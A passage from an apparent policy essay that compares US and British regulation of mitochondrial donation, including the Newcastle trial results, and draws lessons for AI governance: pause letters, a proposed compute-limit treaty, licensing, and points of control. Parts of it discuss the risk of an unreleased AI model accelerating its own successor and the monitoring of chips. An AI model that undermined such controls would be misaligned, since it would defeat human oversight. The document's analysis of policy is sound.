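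*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HFEA's committee had approved 32 applications and refused none, with four more pending. The clinic's figures suggest that this is because the applicants had strong cases, not because the committee approves everything, since the clinic does much of the selecting. Doctors referred 196 women to the programme, and its advice clinic saw 163 of them. Many then decided against treatment, became pregnant naturally or were offered embryo testing instead, and only 36 applied for mitochondrial donation.

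In practice, "serious" has covered more than fatal childhood illness. The largest group of patients, 11 of the 25 who had eggs collected, carried faults that can cause Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which destroys central vision, usually in young adults. Many people who carry the fault never develop the disease. The committee has repeatedly approved these women, though it was not obvious that they would meet the legal test. Blindness is serious by most people's standards, and these women had blind relatives. Still, anyone who pictured only children like Ruth's first child when Parliament voted would be surprised by who has been treated.

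Mitochondrial donation did spread to treating infertility, as Darnovsky feared, but outside the British system. Zhang was selling the technique to older women within about a year of the first birth, and the Greek regulator approved a trial for infertility although Greece had not first spent years licensing the technique for disease. Demand from infertile patients is large enough to attract clinics whether or not another country has made an exception for disease.

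The rider has also remained in force, and the FDA has not allowed a trial. But it governs only applications. When Zhang made an embryo in New York and sent it away, the FDA had to rely on older drug law, and it acted sixteen months after the birth.

### What the Newcastle births have taught

The Newcastle team published its first detailed results in two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. One covers the laboratory work and the pregnancies, and the other covers the care programme and the children's health.

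*Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports on women who had embryo testing, and on others who had pronuclear transfer because their share of faulty mitochondrial DNA was too high for testing to help. Among the women whose eggs were injected with sperm, 8 of 22 (36%) became pregnant in the pronuclear transfer group and 16 of 39 (41%) in the embryo testing group.

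These similar percentages are a weak comparison of the two treatments, because the team did not assign women to a treatment at random and the groups had different mitochondrial faults by design. After pronuclear transfer, 20% of embryo transfers to the womb led to a confirmed pregnancy, compared with 39% after embryo testing. More of the pronuclear transfer pregnancies failed in the first weeks, before a scan could confirm them. Fewer of these women's eggs fertilised normally, perhaps because the clinic had frozen most of them while it waited for a donor, or because the mitochondrial fault itself weakens the egg.

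Published accounts give different numbers of women treated, mostly because they count different stages:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Approved by the HFEA by 1 July 2025 | 35 |
| Approved when the team compiled its results | 32 |
| Had eggs collected for pronuclear transfer | 25 |
| Had eggs injected with sperm | 22 |
| Had pronuclear transfer carried out on at least one egg | 19 |
| Had a pregnancy confirmed by scan | 8 |
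| Had given birth | 7 |

The HFEA said that 25 patients had "undergone pronuclear transfer", but six of those had only reached egg collection or fertilisation. McFarland and colleagues' manuscript also gives 25, for women who had started or finished treatment, while the published version, *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025), gives 22. The pregnancy rate, which matters to a woman deciding whether to apply, depends on which women are counted. Eight pregnancies is 36% of the women whose eggs the clinic tried to fertilise but only 25% of those approved, though some of the others still had eggs in storage and may still conceive.

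The seven mothers had eight babies, including identical twins. The team tested each baby's blood for the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, and most babies' urine as well:

| Child | Disease in the mother's family | Faulty share in blood at birth | Faulty share in urine at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | Fatal heart disease | 5% | 9% |
| Boy | Fatal heart disease | Under 1% | Not detected |
| Boy | Severe heart disease | 16% | 20% |
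| Girl | Blindness | Under 1% | Not detected |
| Girl | Blindness | Under 1% | Not detected |
| Twin boys | Blindness | Not detected (under 3%) | Not available |
| Girl | Blindness | 12% | 13% |

Newcastle Hospitals says these faults cause symptoms only when the faulty share of mitochondrial DNA is above about 80%, so all eight children are well below that level. In six of them the faulty share was at least 95% lower than in the mother's egg, and in the other two it was roughly 77% to 88% lower. For women whose eggs were all heavily affected, this is a large benefit that embryo testing probably could not have provided. When Hyslop and colleagues tested leftover material from the eggs of ten women with a mix of healthy and faulty mitochondrial DNA, seven of the women had no egg with a faulty share under 30%, the clinic's usual cut-off.

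The 12% and 16% results are harder to explain. The team tested 62 pronuclear transfer embryos that were unsuitable for treatment, and none had more than 3.9% faulty copies. There was no sign in the embryologists' notes that unusually large amounts of the mothers' mitochondria had been carried over in these two cases. The most likely explanation is that the faulty copies multiplied faster than the donor's after the transfer, or ended up concentrated in the cells that became the baby. Britain's licensing system made the births and the follow-up possible, but its rules do not let the clinic measure faulty DNA in a pronuclear transfer embryo that it means to use, so the team couldn't check this explanation.

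The Greek infertility trial did measure mitochondrial DNA in both embryos and babies. It treated 25 couples who had been through 159 rounds of IVF between them without a pregnancy, and six babies were born. Barcelona Science Park's *The world's first clinical trial of Maternal Spindle Transfer* (2023) reports that more than 99% of the embryos' mitochondrial DNA came from the donors. In one child, however, the mother's share had risen to about half by birth. The mothers did not have mitochondrial disease, so this did no known harm. If the same happened to a child of Ruth's, about half of the child's mitochondrial DNA could be faulty, which is close to the level at which some faults cause illness.

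Dagan Wells, an Oxford geneticist who worked on the trial, told Scientific American that his team had found carried-over mitochondria in two of seven children conceived this way in Greece. The sample was small, the technique was different, and the trial had no comparison group. But in earlier work, the mother's mitochondrial DNA had taken over completely in about a fifth of the stem cell lines grown from such embryos. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026) write in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* that recent data still raise questions about how reliably the technique prevents disease. Hyslop and colleagues likewise call it a way to reduce risk.

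All eight Newcastle babies were healthy at birth, and five have had no medical problems since. One had a urinary infection. Another began having brief startles at seven months, which doctors diagnosed as a mild form of epilepsy. They stopped without treatment three months later. A third, the girl with 5% faulty copies in her blood, developed high blood fats, which diet corrected, and an abnormal heart rhythm, which medicine controls. Her mother's extremely high blood fats in pregnancy may have contributed. By 18 months, the faulty DNA in the girl's blood was undetectable.

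Newcastle Hospitals argues that harm from the procedure itself would probably show up in the same way in every child. That argument is weak, since a procedure can cause different problems in different children, or a problem in only a few. With only eight children, researchers can't tell these possibilities apart from ordinary childhood illness, especially as IVF and the mothers' own conditions also raise some risks.

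Eight children are too few to tell these possibilities apart from ordinary childhood illness, especially because IVF and the mothers' own conditions also raise some risks.

The children are also very young. The oldest was a little over two in July 2025, according to Scientific American. McFarland and colleagues' manuscript gives the oldest child's age as five, but only two of the children had completed their 18-month assessment, so the lower figure is more plausible. Newcastle will offer check-ups until the children are five. Five of the eight come from families with inherited blindness, which usually begins long after that age, so those check-ups will not show whether the treatment protected their sight. Doctors would need to retest several tissues over many years and follow the girls until they have children.

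Progress has also been slow. Eight years passed between the clinic's licence and its first detailed results, and until then the public knew little beyond a 2023 report in *The Guardian* that up to five children had been born. According to a commentary in BioNews, the delay was due to the Covid pandemic and the work of turning laboratory research into an NHS service. One specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that all the research money "hasn't yet resulted in a dramatic clinical advance". The single supervised clinic has produced useful evidence, as supporters of licensing said it could, but only a little in a decade.

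More evidence should come from Australia, which legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 and chose to begin with research and a clinical trial under licence. Monash University in Melbourne leads the programme, and Mary Herbert, who led the Newcastle laboratory study, now works there. A second group of children, treated by another team, would help show whether the 12% and 16% results were unusual.

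### How far two countries can be compared

Eight births cannot show that licensing is safe or how much the rider has harmed American families. The alternative to the rider in 2015 was an FDA review, not a British licence. Nobody can know whether the FDA would have let a trial begin in 2017 or put it on hold for years while asking for more animal data.

The health systems differ too. The NHS runs and pays for Newcastle's programme, which receives referrals from across the country, so the clinic has little reason to advertise to infertile couples. American fertility clinics are mostly private businesses. If Britain's limits have held partly because of how the NHS pays for treatment, the same limits in an American licence might not hold as well. Britain had also been licensing fertility clinics for more than two decades before it added mitochondrial donation, and the US has no equivalent of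 the HFEA.

Abortion politics makes it even harder to copy the laws from one country to the other. Opponents of abortion are among the rider's strongest supporters, so an American licensing scheme would probably face a fight over its funding every year.

The US can learn from Newcastle, so the two policies are also not independent experiments. The US would lose more knowledge by refusing review if every other country had refused too.

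## What the comparison supports in arguments about governing AI

Nobody appears to have compared the rider with the British licence as models for governing AI. Bioethicists have compared the two, as Eli Adashi of Brown University did in Lab Manager's *Genome Editing*, but only to discuss embryos. People who write about AI have mostly drawn on either the broad international reluctance to modify embryos or the British system of fertility regulation as a whole, and they seem to have overlooked the rider.

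### How writers on AI have used these cases

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A one-line footnote supports the idea that society can pause a dangerous technology by listing examples: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a microbe more dangerous) and eugenics. The footnote cites no law and does not mention Britain, where Parliament had legalised one kind of heritable change eight years earlier.

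Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. At Asilomar, scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. This is a better precedent for a six-month pause than the rider on embryo modification, which has lasted eleven years, because the Asilomar researchers stopped voluntarily and soon started again.

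The institute asked for much more in a new statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supported the project. The organisers of an international summit on gene editing had set very similar conditions in December 2015, when they called it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". Congress passed the rider that same month without any condition for lifting it.

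Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). If Russell is right, the statement is closer to British embryo law than to the rider, because British law forbids a procedure only until somebody has made the case for it. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. British surveys on mitochondrial donation produced opposite results, which is a reason not to rely heavily on one poll.

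The British system has had more careful attention. Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024) has a chapter on IVF and the Warnock committee, which the government set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's 1984 report led to the 1990 Act and the HFEA. Harding, a former political adviser who later worked in AI, sees this history as proof that a democracy can set moral limits on a new technology, and thinks the legal clarity encouraged investment. In *Book Review*, Mike Williams, a canon of Exeter Cathedral, doubts her argument because he thinks one country's experience may not be much help with a global industry, and he worries about how long Britain took.

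A different Harding, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe, took the idea to the House of Lords in January 2026. She argued that the government's AI Security Institute studies what AI models do, but nobody is responsible for deciding what they should do. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records her praise for the Warnock committee, whose 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted for decades. Later that month she asked for a similar commission on superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not take up the idea, replying that the AI Security Institute already works with other research institutes on what AI means for society and the economy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026).

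Microsoft has drawn on genome editing too, with a commissioned case study and a podcast. In the podcast, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discuss what AI companies can learn from US biotechnology regulation. Alta Charo, a law professor who once advised the FDA, says US policymakers decided in the 1980s to regulate the products of biotechnology rather than the technology itself. Daniel Kluttz, a Microsoft manager, calls this "music to my ears". His enthusiasm isn't surprising, since Microsoft sells AI for many uses and would benefit from that approach.

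### Prohibition, licensing or neither

The most detailed case for prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from the view of many experts that AI has roughly a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They point out that nuclear power regulators reject risks hundreds of times smaller. They concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but make an exception here because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values.

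In 2014 the HFEA's scientific panel could name the experiments it still wanted, and in 2016 it could review the results. If nobody can name the experiments that would show a superintelligent system to be safe, a licensing body has no basis for approving it.

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could build more capable systems within the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that this would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead,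 and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

Supporters of licensing can reply that Britain also started with a prohibition. It is a crime there to put an altered embryo in a woman's womb, and the licence is an exception for applicants who can meet set conditions. A regulator who cannot judge an AI system could refuse the licence and say what evidence was missing. This would have the same effect as a ban, but developers would know what they still had to provide. The Future of Life Institute also supported licensing in an October 2023 joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice.

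The danger with licensing is that the regulator approves applications too easily. The HFEA's committee has rarely had to refuse anyone, probably because the Newcastle clinic screens out weak cases first. An AI company applying for a licence would have billions of dollars at stake and would know far more about its model than the officials did. It would have little reason to screen its own applications so strictly.

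The case for neither banning nor licensing AI models rests on Charo's distinction between a hazard, which is something that can go wrong, and a risk, which also depends on how likely it is to hurt someone. The same editing tool is a small risk in a laboratory dish and a large one in a person. Kluttz argues that AI models are similar because people use one model for many purposes, so oversight should concentrate on sensitive uses. A hospital might learn very little from a model's licence about whether to trust the model with diagnoses. Others think a ban would fail. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the proposed prohibition futile and potentially dangerous.

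A government that regulates uses can still ban one of them. The US, for example, regulates most gene therapy through the FDA's ordinary process but refuses to consider heritable changes. However, this approach could miss harm that an AI system does before anyone puts it to a regulated use, which is the danger that worries Scher and colleagues.

Nobody has tested either country's legal mechanism on AI, so the judgments below are inferences from how the two laws operate and from the state of AI law in late 2026.

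### Whether developers need permission first

The rider stops embryo trials because American law already forbids them without an IND in effect. Charo calls this a pre-market control, like the rule that a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Most foods are under post-market control, so a company may start selling them and the FDA can step in if a problem appears. If Congress stopped the FDA from reviewing new drugs, none would reach patients, but if it stopped the FDA from policing food, shops would go on selling it with less supervision.

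The main AI laws of late 2026 are closer to the rules for food. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But the EU's AI Act lets developers release these models without the Commission's prior approval. The Act requires checks before sale for certain high-risk uses, though companies can do many of them themselves and the requirements have not yet taken effect.

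American states rely on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must also register there, but registration does not mean that a model has been approved. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No federal law appears to require a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. In November 2026 President Trump said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

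Suppose a company publishes the documents that California requires and releases an AI model. If the state legislature had copied the rider and barred officials from spending money on reviewing AI models, the company would still release the model on the same day, and officials would know less about it. The rider would stop the release only if California had first made it illegal to release a model without approval.

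Some American politicians have tried to restrain AI regulators to help developers. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. *The Hidden Biotech Stakes of AI Moratorium Debate* (Waters, 2025) reports that by November supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill. They wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules and protect America's lead over China. The moratorium would restrain regulators, as the rider does, but it would remove obstacles for AI companies, whereas the rider prevents embryo trials.

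So the analogy with the rider fails for general-purpose AI. It holds in the few areas where a developer needs permission first, such as AI medical devices, many of which the FDA must clear before sale. The British analogy still holds, but a legislature that wanted an HFEA for AI would have to pass the prohibition as well as create the regulator.

### What the law would have to control

Embryo law in both countries depends on one physical event, a doctor placing an embryo in a womb. Inspectors know where to look because this happens in a clinic, the patient knows about it, and a birth follows if it works.

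AI has at least three possible points of control: training a model, using it inside the company, and releasing it. Release is the most like embryo transfer. It is deliberate and usually public, and a developer who lets people download a model cannot get the copies back. But one release can reach millions of users, so a regulator could not approve each user as the HFEA approves each patient. It could plausibly license AI companies as the HFEA licenses clinics, by checking their staff and security.

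Training an AI model resembles the laboratory stage of embryo work, which both countries leave fairly free. Scher and colleagues want to control training anyway, because it is easier to detect than what happens afterwards. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Their proposed agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. The H100 was a leading AI chip in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000. Enforcing this limit would require far more intrusive searches than anything in embryo law. The limit would also become less useful if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

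The analogy with embryology weakens for the release of an AI model and fails for its use inside the company. An embryo in a dish cannot do anything to anyone outside it, but an unreleased model can write software, run experiments and help build its successor. Scher and colleagues fear that this last use could produce a superintelligent system within months or a few years. A law that applied only at release, as embryo rules apply at transfer, would take effect too late to prevent that. California has covered a little of this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

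### How fast each kind of restraint works

Williams's complaint about time is fair. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, and Parliament did not pass the Act that created the HFEA until 1990. Regulations allowing mitochondrial donation came seven years after the legal power to make them, the first clinic licence two years after that, and the first detailed results another eight years later. Leading AI developers release new models every few months or more often. If a regulator took ten years to learn from the first AI system it licensed, nobody would still be using that system.

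But much of that delay came from biology. Newcastle had to find egg donors, then wait for pregnancies and for the children to grow. Testers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once and have results in days. They could learn faster than the HFEA did about anything a test can reveal, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon. It is harder to test for behaviour that appears only in more capable systems or outside the test. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear at a stage when people could no longer recover from a failure.

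The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in medicine and biology, warned in 2026 that science was overtaking British embryology rules in several areas, including laboratory-grown eggs and sperm and embryo models built from stem cells. An AI law with detailed technical definitions would probably become outdated much sooner.

Congress acted faster than Parliament, passing the rider eight months after Chinese researchers announced that they had edited human embryos. A simple ban takes less drafting than a licensing system, so a government that thought an AI danger was close might sensibly start with a ban and design the licensing system later. Parliament worked in roughly that order. Congress passed its ban in 2015 but has never created a licensing system to replace it, so anyone who proposes a temporary ban on AI should say who will write its replacement and by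 when.

The British timetable is therefore a weak guide to how long an AI licence would take, though it is a good warning that the rules would quickly become outdated. A rider like the US one could restrict AI just as quickly, provided the law already required permission or the new clause bound developers directly.

### Where the work goes and who is harmed

When a fertility patient goes abroad, the country she leaves has still kept the procedure out of its own clinics, and the risk falls mainly on her family. An AI system developed abroad can affect people in a country that banned it, because users can reach it over the internet and attacks made with it can cross borders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of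 years.

Competition between countries has affected even the small field of embryo modification. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA centre that oversees gene therapy, said the US might have to reconsider its ban if other countries allowed the practice. Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* links this to fears that the US could lose its lead in the life sciences. Governments would feel this pressure far more strongly over AI, which they may also want for their armed forces.

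Gene-therapy companies and AI companies also have different interests in restraint. In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations, including the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies, supported a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. One reason, according to the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT 2025), is that ventures that rush ahead could damage public trust in all of genetic medicine. Most of these companies treat people who are already born, so they lose little from a ban on editing embryos and could lose a lot from a scandal. A comparable ban on AI would require the largest AI companies to give up their main product. The Future of Life Institute believes that these companies would like to pause but feel unable to while their rivals continue. If so, a binding rule for everyone might suit them, but a rule in one country would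 not.

The case for restraint is stronger in AI because of who bears the harm. Parents who choose mitochondrial donation accept a risk for their own child, and the HFEA can at least make sure they understand it. Most people whom a dangerous AI system might hurt would have had no part in the decision to build it. Under the rider, American scientists can also wait for Newcastle's results without exposing any American child to the treatment, but if the danger from an AI system is global, a country that waits for another's experiment shares the risk.

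The analogy doesn't support a ban on AI work in one country, because the work could move to another. A licence in one country has the same weakness. Either would work better as part of an international agreement, but neither embryo law offers a model for one. Scher and colleagues look instead to the control of nuclear and chemical weapons.

### Annual renewal or a standing regulator

Congress must renew the rider every year or it expires, while the HFEA continues until Parliament abolishes it. Congress has kept the same wording since 2015, although annual renewal should in theory make legislators look again at the evidence. The one serious attempt to reopen the question, in 2019, lasted less than two weeks. The rider has survived largely because it is attached to a bill that Congress has to pass, and because few organised interests have fought hard to remove it.

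An annual restraint on AI would have much richer opponents than the embryo rule has. Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws tried again within months of losing 99 to 1, and again chose a large bill that Congress was expected to pass. AI companies could do the same every year against a spending clause that limited them, and they would need to succeed only once. A lapse of a few weeks might also do more damage than it would in embryology, because a company could release a trained model in an afternoon, while a doctor who wanted to start a trial would need a patient, a donor and thirty days without an objection from the FDA.

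A standing regulator avoids that cliff edge and can build up knowledge from one application to the next, but its framework can become outdated. The HFEA's discussion paper *Regulatory reform* (2022) noted that the regulator's powers were more than thirty years old, because Parliament had left its basic framework alone in 2008. The HFEA's later *Strategy 2025-2028* describes an increasingly commercial fertility industry that offers services online, which the regulatory model "was not designed for".

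This part of the comparison holds better than the others because it depends more on how legislatures behave than on the technology. A standing AI regulator would need the power to revise technical limits without waiting for a new Act. Scher and colleagues allow for this by letting the coalition change its training thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Parliament kept the equivalent decision for itself, and must vote on new regulations before a clinic can use a third method of mitochondrial donation. That has given the British limits a good deal of democratic authority, and the slow process suits a clinic that treats a few patients a year.
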